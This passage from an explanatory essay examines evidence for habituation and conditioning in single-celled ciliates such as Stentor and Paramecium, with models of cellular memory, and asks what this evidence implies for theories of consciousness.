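# Learning in single-celled organisms and what it means for theories of consciousness

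## Paramecium, Stentor and the question of consciousness without neurons

*Paramecium* and *Stentor* are single-celled organisms that live in ponds and lakes. Both are ciliates, which swim and feed by beating thousands of hair-like projections called cilia. Neither has a nervous system, but both change their behaviour with experience. *Stentor*, for instance, stops reacting to a harmless tap that is repeated (habituation), though biologists still dispute whether ciliates can learn that one event predicts another. General anaesthetics, the drugs that make surgical patients unconscious, also reversibly disable both organisms.

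In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings argued that single-celled organisms learn, against the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who attributed their behaviour to tropisms, fixed reactions to stimuli such as light, gravity and chemicals. Whether they learn matters for consciousness because many scientific theories of consciousness are about brains. An organism that learns without a brain might be a counterexample to some of these theories, or it might only show that learning has less to do with consciousness than people tend to assume.

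### Two ciliates

*Paramecium* is a slipper-shaped cell, 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres long depending on the species. One well-studied species has about 4,000 cilia. They beat 10 to 20 times a second and drive the cell along a spiral path at roughly a millimetre per second. Other cilia, in a groove on one side, sweep bacteria and algae towards the mouth. When the cell runs into something solid, it backs off for a fraction of a second, swings its front end round and sets off in a new direction. Biologists call this the avoiding reaction, and much of *Paramecium*'s behaviour is based on it.

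Brette (2021), in *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*, traces the electrical events that make *Paramecium* back up and turn when its front touches something. The cell keeps its interior at about −20 to −30 millivolts relative to the water outside, and its internal calcium concentration at least several hundred times lower. A touch on the front opens channels in the membrane that respond to mechanical force. Calcium flows in, and the inside becomes less negative (depolarisation). If this change is large enough, it opens voltage-sensitive channels in the cilia and more calcium enters, producing a brief spike of voltage (an action potential). Once the calcium in the cilia rises above about one micromolar, their power stroke points forwards instead of backwards and the cell swims in reverse. The cell then binds the calcium or pumps it out. The cilia at the front recover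 before those at the back, which probably helps turn the cell, though the details are still unclear.

A harder knock produces a bigger spike and a longer retreat. A touch on the rear has the opposite electrical effect. Potassium flows out, the inside of the cell becomes more negative (hyperpolarisation), and the cilia beat up to twice as fast, so the cell darts forwards.

*Stentor coeruleus*, the species used in most of the learning experiments, is far larger. Echigoya, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Switching of behavioral modes and their modulation by a geometrical cue*, put it at 0.5 to 1 millimetre. The review *What determines cell size?* cites an older measurement of 1.4 to 2.8 millimetres for fully extended cells. The cell is shaped like a trumpet. Its narrow end grips a dead leaf or another surface with a sticky holdfast, and its wide end bears a ring of densely packed cilia around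 the mouth. Wan, Hürlimann and colleagues (2019), in *Reorganization of complex ciliary flows around regenerating Stentor coeruleus*, describe this ring as about 250 small plates, each with two or three rows of 20 to 25 cilia. The ring therefore has at least 10,000 cilia. As they beat, they draw in a vortex of water that carries food to the mouth. Shorter cilia along the body let the cell swim when it detaches.

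A jolt makes an anchored *Stentor* contract into a ball. Much as in *Paramecium*, the touch depolarises the membrane, an action potential follows, and calcium enters. In *Stentor*, however, the calcium acts on contractile fibres under the cell surface. *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Makushok and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contraction takes a few milliseconds and the re-extension about a minute. A contracted cell cannot feed, so a cell that reacted to every ripple would lose feeding time.

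### Neurons, synapses and the standard account of learning

Like *Paramecium*, neurons hold a negative resting voltage and fire action potentials. The calcium channels in *Paramecium*'s cilia also belong to a family found in the neurons, heart and muscles of mammals. Some biologists have called *Paramecium* a "swimming neuron" for this reason, though it has no other neurons to connect with.

Animal neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. At a chemical synapse, a spike in the first neuron releases a substance that opens channels in the second and raises or lowers its voltage. The size of this voltage change is the strength of the synapse. Experience can change that strength, which is called synaptic plasticity. In the standard account, animals store what they learn this way, and the altered connection is the memory. In the best-known version, the Hebbian synapse,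 the strength changes when the two neurons fire close together in time, sometimes within milliseconds. For example, if a neuron that responds to a tone is weakly connected to one that triggers a blink, and repeatedly fires just before it, the connection strengthens until the tone alone can cause a blink.

Like *Stentor*, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, stops responding to repeated taps. Its touch neurons trigger the initial response mainly through direct electrical contacts, whereas this loss of response, called habituation, depends on chemical synapses. *Integrin–Talin axis regulates mechanosensory presynaptic development and behavioral habituation to mechanical stimulation* reports that habituation was disrupted in worms with an impaired form of talin, a protein that affects how the touch neurons develop their side of these synapses.

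*Stentor* cannot learn by strengthening synapses, because a synapse joins two cells and *Stentor* is only one. Ciliates also do not seem to have an internal electrical substitute for a network. Brette notes that the voltage in *Paramecium* is practically the same everywhere in the cell, which makes it electrically much simpler than a single large neuron in the human cortex. It has no separate electrical compartments whose links it could strengthen one by one. *Paramecium* does have some of the chemistry of synapses, since it has receptors for GABA, a common neurotransmitter, and releases GABA when stimulated.

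*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* defines learning broadly, as any persistent and adaptive change in an organism's behaviour as a function of its experience. This definition also covers things like maturation and shifts in motivation, which is a drawback, but it leaves the mechanism open and so does not rule out learning in a single cell. The review adds that some critics doubt that synaptic plasticity explains memory even in animals. One of their objections is that the molecules of a synapse turn over too quickly to hold a memory for years, and some of them think that molecules inside the neuron store it instead. The more orthodox view is that such molecules only help to build and adjust synapses, but this cannot apply to a cell that has no synapses.

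### What "consciousness" means here

In this debate, consciousness means phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be the organism. Feeling pain and seeing a particular shade of green are examples. Philosophers distinguish it from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. A jolt makes *Stentor* contract, and if *Stentor* is phenomenally conscious, the jolt also feels like something to it, however faintly.

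Consciousness is easy to confuse with several related notions. Sensing requires only that a change in the surroundings reliably changes the organism's state. Information processing is the use of such states to produce one output rather than another. People use "intelligence" to mean success at reaching goals in varied circumstances, and "cognition" to mean acquiring, storing and using information, which would include learning. These notions all concern what a system does. For instance, we can establish that *Paramecium* detects acids, combines that signal with others and changes course accordingly, and still not know whether it experiences anything.

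Ordinary language blurs the line between sensing and experience. Tomasik (2017), in *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms*, quotes the biologist Dennis Bray's statement that "single cells are aware of their surroundings", which Bray explains in terms of detecting chemicals, vibrations, light and so on. The statement is true as a claim about sensing, but it would be a mistake to read it as a claim about experience. In another passage that Tomasik collects, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether an amoeba moving towards food is seeking or just "seeking", and replies that we can predict its behaviour equally well either way. This seems right, but it means that watching the behaviour won't tell us which description is correct.

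Experiments on humans support distinguishing cognition from consciousness. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) reviews studies of masking, in which an image is shown briefly and a second image, shown just after it, prevents the viewer from consciously seeing the first. In one experiment, people responded faster to a visible arrow when a hidden arrow had pointed the same way, so their brains must have processed the hidden one. Other experiments suggest that people can extract the meaning of words they do not consciously see, and even learn features of an image they remain unaware of throughout the experiment.

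It is hard to prove that a stimulus was wholly unconscious, and the people in these experiments were awake and having other experiences. The results therefore don't show that an organism with no experiences could learn in the same way. They do give a reason not to infer that an organism experienced a stimulus merely because it processed the stimulus and changed as a result, since humans sometimes seem to do this without experiencing the stimulus.

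No existing test can settle whether a ciliate is conscious, and researchers can't ask it about its experience as they can with a human. Mudrik et al. (2025) list what consciousness is and how to identify conscious states among the field's core unanswered questions.

### Three ways a single cell can bear on a theory

Facts about ciliates can still put pressure on theories of consciousness. They do so through three kinds of argument, which need different premises.

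**The argument from sufficiency.** If a feature is enough for consciousness according to some theory, and a cell has that feature, then either the cell is conscious or the theory is false. One simple theory is that a closed loop of perception and action is enough. *Paramecium* has such a loop, because touching an obstacle makes it move, and moving changes what it touches next. So either *Paramecium* is conscious or this theory is false.

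Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) made this kind of argument about tiny networks in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. If recurrence (later stages of processing feeding signals back to earlier ones) suffices for consciousness, then two neurons connected to each other are conscious. If a perception–action loop suffices, then so is a thermostat. They found that adding the obvious further requirements does not help much. For example, ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, would meet a requirement for a large number of neurons, but it is hard to see why they should be any more conscious than a row of three. They concluded that features like recurrence are probably necessary parts of a full account, but that something is still missing.

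A defender can accept the consequence, as Tononi and Koch (2015) do for integrated information theory. The theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure, and they state that consciousness can occur in some very simple systems. Alternatively, a defender can deny that the theory ever made F sufficient on its own. *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, objects that some of the theories under attack were only meant to explain why *brain-like* systems are conscious, so testing them on anything smaller attacks a straw man. That is a fair objection, but the defender must then explain what "brain-like" adds. The critic, in turn, can't reject a theory for implying that the cell is conscious without a reason to think that it isn't, and often the only reason offered is that the idea seems absurd.

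The **argument from necessity** applies to theories that make some feature F necessary for consciousness. If a cell lacks F but is conscious, the theory is false. For example, a theory that requires synapses is false if *Stentor*, which has none, is conscious.

The argument is valid, but it depends on the claim that *Stentor* is conscious. The evidence for that claim can't come from a rival theory that already counts cells as conscious, since a supporter of the synaptic theory has no reason to accept such a theory. People who make this argument usually point to what ciliates can do, or to the effects of anaesthetics on them. Those observations would have to be enough to show that *Stentor* is conscious. Its lack of synapses doesn't count against the synaptic theory by itself, because the theory predicts that something without synapses is not conscious.

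A marker of consciousness is an observable trait that is supposed to make it more likely that an organism is conscious. If a cell has the trait but we have reason to think the cell is not conscious, the trait is weaker evidence of consciousness than it seemed.

In a dead-end channel too narrow to turn round in, *Paramecium* bumps against the end repeatedly. After about a minute it begins to back up much further, by several millimetres, which may let it get out. If *Paramecium* is not conscious, then persistent, changing attempts to escape from a trap are poor evidence of consciousness in other organisms, at least on their own.

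The strength of a marker depends on how much more common it is among conscious systems than among the rest. If, hypothetically, 90% of conscious organisms and 10% of non-conscious ones had a trait, finding it would multiply the odds of consciousness by nine. If the second figure were 60%, the multiplier would be only 1.5. A marker can still be useful if a single non-conscious cell has the trait, but it would be much weaker if a whole phylum of them did.

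This argument and the argument from necessity can start from the same observation and reach opposite conclusions. Someone who is confident that a trait indicates consciousness will conclude that the ciliate is conscious and that theories requiring neurons are probably wrong, while someone who is confident that ciliates are not conscious will conclude that the trait is a bad indicator. Choosing between these conclusions requires knowing which starting assumption has better support apart from the observation itself.

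One clear case of learning in a single cell is enough to show that learning does not require synapses or large networks of neurons. This result is not trivial. Wallace Marshall, whose laboratory studies *Stentor*, remarks in UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) that people usually think learning must arise from such networks. The worm may still rely on its synapses for something that *Stentor* does by other means. The result also does not refute a theory on which *consciousness* needs synapses, unless the kind of learning that ciliates manage requires consciousness or is good evidence of it.

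## Habituation in single cells and how the memory is stored

Habituation has the best evidence of any form of learning claimed for single cells. A declining response to a repeated harmless stimulus counts as habituation only if neither fatigue nor sensory failure explains the decline. When taps come once a minute, most *Stentor coeruleus* cells contract at the first tap, but after half an hour most stay extended.

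Researchers identify habituation from a list of ten hallmarks, which Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer drew up for animals in 1966 and others revised in 2009. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, count only two of them as necessary. The response must fall towards a stable level as the stimulus repeats, and it must recover once the stimulus stops. The rest describe features that some habituating systems have and others lack. These include:

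- *Frequency sensitivity*: more frequent stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline, and also a faster recovery afterwards.
- *Intensity sensitivity*: weak stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline than strong ones, which may produce none.
- *Potentiation*: after the response has recovered, a second series of stimuli produces faster habituation than the first did.
- *Stimulus specificity*: the organism still responds to a different stimulus.
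- *Dishabituation*: a different stimulus, usually a strong one, restores the response to the original stimulus.

*Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* uses recovery to distinguish habituation from fatigue, but a tired muscle also recovers with rest, so changing the stimulus is a better test than recovery alone. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the slime mould *Physarum* (a giant cell with many nuclei), describes an experiment in which the slime mould had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. Over five days it gradually stopped avoiding the quinine, but it still avoided caffeine. Slime moulds habituated to caffeine still avoided quinine, whereas general exhaustion would have weakened both reactions.

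### Escalating responses in *Stentor roeselii*

The most famous early evidence that experience changes a single cell's behaviour comes from responses that escalate instead of fading. Jennings described them in 1906, the year he published *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*. He used a pipette to squirt carmine, a red dye, at *Stentor roeselii*, a relative of *S. coeruleus* that spends much of its time anchored to a surface. According to Science News, the cell first bent away from the stream. If the carmine kept coming, the cell reversed its cilia and drove water out of its mouth. Then it contracted, and finally it let go and swam away. The same irritant produced different responses at different times, so something inside the cell must have changed.

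A 1967 attempt to repeat Jennings's experiment failed. According to Popular Science's *These single-cell organisms don't need brains to make up their minds*, all the cells swam off at the first dose, and biologists dismissed his results. But Scientific American reports that the 1967 team had used *S. coeruleus*, which strongly prefers swimming to staying put. A cell that swims away immediately has no chance to show the earlier steps.

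Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the experiment with *S. roeselii* from a golf course pond in England. Carmine rarely provoked a reaction in their experiments, so they used tiny polystyrene beads instead. Using video recordings and statistical analysis, they confirmed that the cells had a hierarchy of avoidance responses, as Jennings had reported. The study was not an exact replication because the irritant was different.

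They also found that the choice between contracting and detaching resembled the toss of a fair coin. If each choice is independent of earlier ones, a cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to detach at the next squirt than a cell that has contracted once, so this part of the sequence does not require the cell to keep count. But the cell reaches this stage only after milder responses have failed, which does seem to require some lasting change.

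The team regarded the hierarchy as a sequence of decisions and, according to SciTechDaily, distinguished it from both habituation and Pavlovian conditioning, the kind of learning Beatrice Gelber claimed to have found in *Paramecium* in the 1950s. This seems right, because a habituating organism comes to treat the stimulus as harmless, whereas these cells acted as if it were getting worse.

### Wood's experiments and the case against fatigue

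In 1969 D. C. Wood published the first detailed measurements of habituation in *S. coeruleus*. He tapped anchored cells repeatedly and found many of the hallmarks of habituation known from animals. One was potentiation, in which the cells contracted about as readily after a rest as before, but their response declined faster in a second series of taps.

Several later results make fatigue an unlikely explanation. Rajan and Marshall, in *Cellular cognition*, note that a habituated *Stentor* still contracts if it is tapped harder or exposed to light, so it still has the energy to contract and its contractile fibres still work. Repeated hard taps, which should tire the cell most, prevent habituation instead of speeding it up. Wood also found that the degree of habituation depended on the number and pattern of taps, not on how often the cell had contracted. If contracting wore the cell out, the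 number of contractions should have mattered.

A touch causes a voltage change called the receptor potential, which comes before the action potential. Rajan and colleagues (2023) summarise Wood's electrical recordings, in which the receptor potential shrank during habituation while the action potential stayed almost the same. This suggests that the change happens before the action potential. A habituated cell can therefore still fire an action potential, but an ordinary tap is less likely to trigger one.

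Wood inferred that the touch-sensitive channels had changed their response to voltage, perhaps because an enzyme had attached phosphate groups to them (phosphorylation), and that the cell had not lost any of them. He also found that stimulating one region of the surface habituated the whole cell. Some signal must therefore spread through the cell, and the channels do not simply wear out through their own use.

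### Sudden changes in individual cells

The proportion of cells that contract can decline gradually even if each cell changes abruptly. When Rajan and colleagues tracked 22 cells individually, 20 showed a significant drop in how often they contracted, and none showed evidence of a second drop. The timing varied between cells, roughly as it would if every tap had the same chance of causing the drop. A model of gradual change fitted the timing much worse, though the team could not strictly rule it out.

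They described this with a model in which a cell is either responsive or unresponsive. Suppose, for illustration, that responsive cells contract at 90% of taps and unresponsive cells at 10%. At each tap, a responsive cell has a 10% chance of becoming unresponsive, and an unresponsive cell has a 2% chance of switching back. A responsive cell becomes unresponsive abruptly, after ten taps on average. But if all the cells start out responsive, the proportion contracting falls gradually from 90% to about 23%, because the cells switch at different times.

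The model was less successful at explaining recovery after the tapping stops. Marshall acknowledges in *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism* that it could not account for several features of this recovery. The model also did not explain how many molecules could switch together.

### A memory that leaks

Many models of habituation use a leaky integrator. This is a quantity that each stimulus raises and that drains away between stimuli, like water in a bucket with a hole. In its simplest form, the memory *x* obeys

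$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta u - \alpha x$$

where *u* is the stimulus, β sets how much the stimulus adds, and α sets how fast the memory drains. Smart and colleagues multiply the stimulus by 1/(1 + *x*ᴺ) to get the response. When *x* is small, this factor is close to 1 and the stimulus has nearly its full effect. As *x* grows, the factor shrinks.

Suppose that each tap adds 1 to *x*, that *x* halves between taps, and that the cell contracts with probability 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the value just before the tap. At the first tap *x* is 0, so the cell is certain to contract. The tap raises *x* to 1, which falls to 0.5 by the second tap, so the probability is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The second tap raises *x* to 1.5, which falls to 0.75 by the third, so the probability is 0.57. With further taps, the value of *x* before each tap approaches 1. At that level, each tap raises *x* to 2 and it halves back to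 1 before the next, so the probability levels off at 0.5.

With half as many taps per hour, *x* has twice as long to drain, so it falls to a quarter of its value between taps. It levels off at one third, and the probability settles at 0.75. The table also includes a case with no leak, in which only the number of taps matters.

| What happens to *x* between taps | Tap 1 | Tap 2 | Tap 3 | Tap 4 | Limit |
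|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a half | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Falls to a quarter (slower tapping) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Does not fall | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |

When the tapping stops, *x* falls and the response returns. After ten intervals without a tap, the fast-tapped cell's response probability is back to 0.998. One variable is therefore enough to produce the two necessary hallmarks and the faster decline under faster tapping.

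The model can also produce the abrupt changes that Rajan and colleagues saw, if N is large. With N = 10, the response drops from 0.90 at *x* = 0.8 to 0.14 at *x* = 1.2.

Smart and colleagues prove that a system whose response cannot go below zero must be nonlinear to habituate. In a linear system, the response to two bursts of taps is the sum of the responses to each burst alone, so the earlier burst cannot weaken the response to the later one. In the worked example, *x* is linear, and dividing by 1 + *x* makes the system nonlinear.

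However, a single leaky integrator predicts the wrong pattern of recovery. Animals often recover sooner after frequent stimuli than after infrequent ones, but in this model the fast-tapped cell always takes longer to recover. In the example, *x* is 2 just after the last fast tap and 1.33 just after the last slow one, and it drains at the same rate in both cases.

John Staddon, an early modeller of habituation, showed how to fix this by connecting integrators in a chain. For example, a fast-draining memory can feed a slow-draining one. Under rapid tapping, the fast memory stays full and blocks most of the signal from reaching the slow one. Under slow tapping, the fast memory empties between taps, so more of the signal gets through and fills the slow memory. The cell then takes longer to recover.

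### The Harvard measurements

*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026), a Harvard study in *eLife*, is the most detailed test of these ideas so far. The researchers placed dishes of 20 to 30 cells above a small electric piston that tapped the dishes. Each cell received 60 taps, rested, and received 60 more. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart, and the rest lasted one, two, three or five hours. The team tested 100 cells in each of the 12 combinations, which gave them 144,000 responses to analyse.

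Recovery followed the pattern that a single integrator cannot produce. After an hour's rest, cells tapped every minute had regained 70% of their initial response, compared with 47% for cells tapped every two minutes and 33% for those tapped every three. However, 60 taps take three times as long at three-minute intervals as at one-minute intervals, so the groups differed in more than the interval. No experiment can vary the interval while holding both the number of taps and the total time constant.

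The decline fits the leaky integrator less well. Cells took about 11 taps to reach half their initial response at one-minute intervals, 12 at two minutes and 13 at three, and the differences were within the uncertainty. The final levels did not differ significantly either, whereas in the worked example halving the tapping rate raises the limit from 0.5 to 0.75. A memory with no leak would explain why only the number of taps seemed to matter, but not why the cells recovered. The paper suggests that *Stentor* might somehow compensate for a threefold difference in timing. Timing does matter over a wider range, since Rajan and colleagues had found that taps 1.2 seconds apart habituate cells faster than taps a minute apart.

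The new data also suggest that cells don't always change abruptly. The fitted curves for individual cells were steep at one-minute intervals but much more gradual at two and three minutes.

### Potentiation and a second memory

In the Harvard study, cells that had been tapped once a minute and then rested for an hour needed 36% fewer taps in a second series to fall to half their starting response. Results varied widely, and some cells habituated more slowly the second time. The faster habituation looks like potentiation, but the first memory may simply not have fully faded.

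In the worked example, suppose a cell rests for five intervals after a long fast series. Its *x* falls to about 0.06, and its responses in the new series begin 0.94, 0.653, 0.566, compared with 1, 0.667, 0.571 in the first. Every response is a little lower because the cell started with some of the old memory left, not because it learns faster. The criterion that Smart and colleagues use still counts this as potentiation, so they say that their one-variable model has it.

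The Harvard team therefore distinguished this weak potentiation from a strong kind, in which the response falls at a different rate even when it starts from the same level. One variable cannot produce strong potentiation. In the worked example, if the current response is *y*, then *x* is 1/*y* − 1, so the next response is 2*y*/(1 + 2*y*). A response of 0.67 is followed by one of 0.57 whether the cell is in its first series or its tenth.

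So if a cell's response falls faster from 0.67 in the second series than it did in the first, something other than *x*, which we can call *z*, must differ between the two series. *z* might build up during the first series, drain over hours instead of minutes, and increase the amount each tap adds to *x*. If *z* doubled that amount, a fully recovered cell's responses in the second series would be 1, 0.5, 0.4 instead of 1, 0.67, 0.57.

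To look for this, the team plotted how fast the response was falling against its current level. If potentiation were only incomplete recovery, the plot for the second series would match the first, but without its highest part. The plots differed in all 12 conditions. How fully a cell recovered also did not correlate significantly with how much faster it habituated the second time, as expected if *x* and *z* drain separately.

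One of the reviewers for *eLife*, whose own group had reported potentiation in *Stentor*, had long suspected that incomplete recovery explained the effect and found the new analysis convincing. This reviewer also noted that the condition with two-minute taps and a one-hour rest gave odd results in the second series. The authors attributed this to the shape of the fitted curve and promised to discuss it. The other reviewer thought readers needed more guidance through the potentiation analysis. The authors also agreed to make their claims about how potentiation fades with longer rests more open-ended.

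The argument for *z* also assumes that each level of response corresponds to a single value of *x*, a weakness the paper acknowledges in general terms. The assumption fails if the response is flat over a range of *x* and then drops steeply. With N = 10, for instance, a cell with a leftover *x* of 0.5 would respond at 0.999, so it would look fully recovered but need fewer taps to reach the drop. The steep curves at one-minute intervals may be close to this case. The more gradual curves at two and three minutes are less vulnerable to this problem and also show potentiation, so a second memory is probably the better explanation.

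One proposed test is more direct. An experimenter would interrupt a series of taps, restore the cell's response to its starting level by some other means, and see whether the cell still habituates faster when the taps resume. If it does, the cell has kept a record that its current responsiveness does not show.

### What the memory is made of

These models don't specify what *x* and *z* physically are. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) report that cells habituated faster and stayed habituated for longer when treated with cycloheximide and puromycin, two drugs that block protein synthesis. They had expected the drugs to impair learning, because lasting memories in animals often require new proteins.

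This is less surprising if the cell needs new protein to forget. Blocking protein synthesis would then slow the leak in the integrator. As the table shows, a memory that leaks less between taps produces a steeper decline and takes longer to disappear afterwards, so a slower leak would explain both results.

An earlier model by Rajan and Marshall works in much this way. Taps inactivate the touch receptors or lead the cell to break them down, and the response returns as the cell makes new ones. Marshall describes a fast process in this model, in which the cell takes receptors in from its surface and recycles them, and a slow one, in which it breaks them down and makes new ones. These may correspond to the fast and slow memories in the Harvard data, but no one has shown that they do. The breakdown of receptors is also hard to reconcile with Wood's recordings, which suggested that the receptors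 had changed rather than decreased in number.

Forming the memory appears to involve calcium and phosphorylation. The UCSF team measured which proteins and genes changed as cells habituated and recovered. The candidates included calcium-binding proteins, enzymes that remove phosphate groups, and relatives of CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups when calcium activates it. Neurons use CaMKII to adjust the sensitivity of their receptors.

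When the team added calcium to the water, learning improved, and drugs that block the attachment or removal of phosphate groups impaired it. According to the version of the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, reducing the amount of one calcium-binding protein made cells habituate faster, so that protein may normally slow habituation.

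According to UCSF's summary, each jolt lets calcium into the cell, which triggers CaMKII to tag certain proteins, and the tags probably alter how the cell senses touch. The evidence for calcium and phosphorylation in general is good, since several different interventions support it. The evidence for CaMKII in particular is weaker because it comes largely from KN-93, a CaMKII inhibitor that reduced both the speed and the extent of habituation. KN-93 also blocks voltage-gated calcium channels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drug acted through the enzyme or the calcium supply. If a phosphorylated protein holds the memory, it has not been identified.

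When a habituated *Stentor* divides, its daughters can stay habituated. This makes sense if the memory consists of altered receptors spread over the cell surface, because each daughter would inherit some of them. Another ciliate, *Spirostomum*, can habituate even without its nucleus, which suggests that the memory need not involve switching genes on or off.

### Biochemical models and designed circuits

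Eckert and colleagues (2024) asked which chemical networks could produce habituation. They began with two arrangements common in cells. In negative feedback, the response activates its own inhibitor. In an incoherent feedforward loop, the stimulus activates both the response and, by a separate route, an inhibitor of it. Either can make a response decline with repetition, but neither alone reproduces frequency sensitivity. Following Staddon, they connected these units in series.

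Pesheva's *How Cells Habituate* reports that the researchers found four networks with the hallmarks they were looking for, each with two memories that decayed at different speeds. The networks reproduced recovery, potentiation, and sensitivity to both frequency and intensity. Rajan and Marshall point out that the networks lacked stimulus specificity and dishabituation. At the time, no one had shown in single cells that the speed of recovery depends on the rate of stimulation. The Harvard measurements have since shown this in *Stentor*, which supports models with more than one timescale.

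Pesheva presents this computer study as evidence that ciliates and human cells could habituate as animals do. The study shows that ordinary cell chemistry would be enough for much of habituation. Because the proteins in its networks are abstract, it does not show which cells, if any, use these particular networks.

Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, designed a habituating circuit for the bacterium *E. coli* from well-understood genetic parts. The stimulus is a small signalling molecule that enters the cell and binds to a receptor. The resulting complex switches on two genes. One makes a fluorescent protein, whose glow is the response, and the other makes a repressor that shuts off the fluorescent protein's gene. The fluorescent protein breaks down quickly and the repressor slowly, a hundred times more slowly in one of their simulations, so the repressor accumulates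 with each pulse of the signalling molecule and the glow gets dimmer.

The repressor corresponds to *x*. At concentration *I*, it multiplies the output by 1/(1 + *I*²), which is the formula from Smart and colleagues with N = 2. The memory builds up only if the pauses between pulses are short enough. Making more repressor per pulse strengthens habituation but also weakens the response to the first pulse. Adding a positive feedback loop to the same kinds of parts produces sensitisation, in which the response grows with repetition.

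Pla-Mauri and Solé simulated these circuits but did not build them. If they worked as designed, they would be much slower than a nervous system, because the cell has to make and break down proteins to form and lose the memory. *Stentor* can be quicker because it modifies proteins it already has.

### Where learning shades into adaptation

Bacteria also retain effects of past conditions without being engineered to do so. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (2026) describes a study in which researchers followed individual *E. coli* cells as nutrient levels alternated between high and low. Cells that had lived through rapid changes adjusted their growth better than cells from stable conditions, and the effect lasted across generations.

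The results show that a bacterium's growth depends on its history as well as its present surroundings. A cell that still contains proteins it made in its previous surroundings will respond differently to a new environment, which could be called a memory or just a delay in adjusting. Whether this is learning depends on the definition, but it would probably qualify under the broad one in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, if growth is a kind of behaviour. The bacterial study did not test habituation, which is a shrinking response to one repeated stimulus.

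Engineers and systems biologists use "adaptation" more narrowly. A system adapts perfectly if its output returns to its original level after a lasting change in input, whatever the size of the change. The signalling network that *E. coli* uses to follow chemical gradients does this, and biologists have modelled it as an integrator with no leak.

Smart and colleagues show that a system can adapt in this sense without habituating, or habituate without adapting. One of their examples is a weight on a spring, with its speed as the output. Under a constant push the weight always comes to rest eventually, so it adapts perfectly. But if friction is low, it swings back and forth, and its responses to repeated pushes need not shrink steadily, so it may not habituate. The leaky integrator habituates to pulses but usually doesn't adapt perfectly, because its output under a constant stimulus usually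 settles above zero.

This distinction does not separate learning from simpler processes. A circuit made of a resistor, a capacitor and a diode also responds less and less to repeated voltage pulses and recovers when they stop. If those two hallmarks are enough for learning, the circuit learns, which is one reason to doubt that habituation alone indicates experience.

*Stentor* shows more of the hallmarks of habituation than the simplest circuit does. Strong potentiation requires at least two memories, and the Harvard data suggest that *Stentor* has them. But an engineer could presumably build a second electronic memory, so requiring more hallmarks sets a higher standard without sharply separating cells from circuits.

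*Stentor*'s behavior may not count as habituation, because its memory seems to lie in its touch receptors, and definitions of habituation usually exclude sensory adaptation, in which a sense organ becomes less sensitive. A habituated cell still contracts in response to light, but this does not rule out sensory adaptation, because less sensitive touch receptors would not affect its response to light. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, relies on its synapses to habituate.

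However, touching one part of a *Stentor* habituates the whole cell, the effects of a series of taps can last for hours, and a cell that seems to have recovered can still habituate faster the next time. A receptor that merely became less sensitive with use would not produce all of these effects. In animals, one cell can detect a touch and another can store the memory, but *Stentor* has to do both in the same cell, so the distinction between sensory adaptation and learning may be clear only in animals.

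## Pavlovian conditioning in Paramecium and Stentor

In Pavlovian conditioning, an organism comes to respond to a neutral stimulus because that stimulus predicts a significant one. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food. A *Stentor* needs a record of only one kind of stimulus to habituate, but conditioning requires a record of how two stimuli are related. Whether a single cell can keep such a record matters for theories of consciousness because unlimited associative learning, a proposed marker of consciousness, is an open-ended form of the same ability.

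Other changes can look like conditioning. Suppose a researcher repeatedly vibrates a cell just before shocking it, and the cell starts to recoil at the vibration. The shocks may have made the cell react more strongly to everything, which is sensitisation. Or its reaction to the vibration may have grown because it experienced both stimuli, whether or not they came together, which psychologists call pseudo-conditioning. To rule out both explanations, the researcher needs a second group of cells that gets the same number of vibrations and shocks, but not in pairs.

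Training small aquatic organisms may change the water instead of the cell. Several researchers tried to train ciliates with shock or heat in the 1930s, and in 1939 Grabowski suggested that changes in the water's chemistry could explain results like theirs.

### Gelber's wire experiments

The psychologist Beatrice Gelber ran the most systematic early tests, which she began as a graduate student at Indiana University. *Paramecium* eats bacteria, so she tested whether it would learn to approach a wire that she had repeatedly coated with them. Samuel Gershman and colleagues reconstruct her designs in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021).

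In her first experiment, published in 1952, Gelber tested *Paramecium aurelia* with a bare wire before and after training. During training she coated the wire with bacteria on every third trial and held it in the culture for 15 seconds. A second group had both tests but no training. After training, more cells clung to the bare wire than before, and more than in the untrained group. According to *The 120-Year-Old Debate*, an article from the Marine Biological Laboratory, she wiped and sterilised the wire before testing the cells, so bacteria left on the wire itself are an unlikely explanation.

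The trained cells had also had more exposure to the wire than the untrained ones. In a second experiment, Gelber gave one group the same kind of training with only a bare wire, and these cells did not come to cling to it, so familiarity with the wire was not enough. However, neither experiment included a group that received bacteria while the wire was absent. The experiments therefore show that the food mattered, but not that it had to be presented together with the wire.

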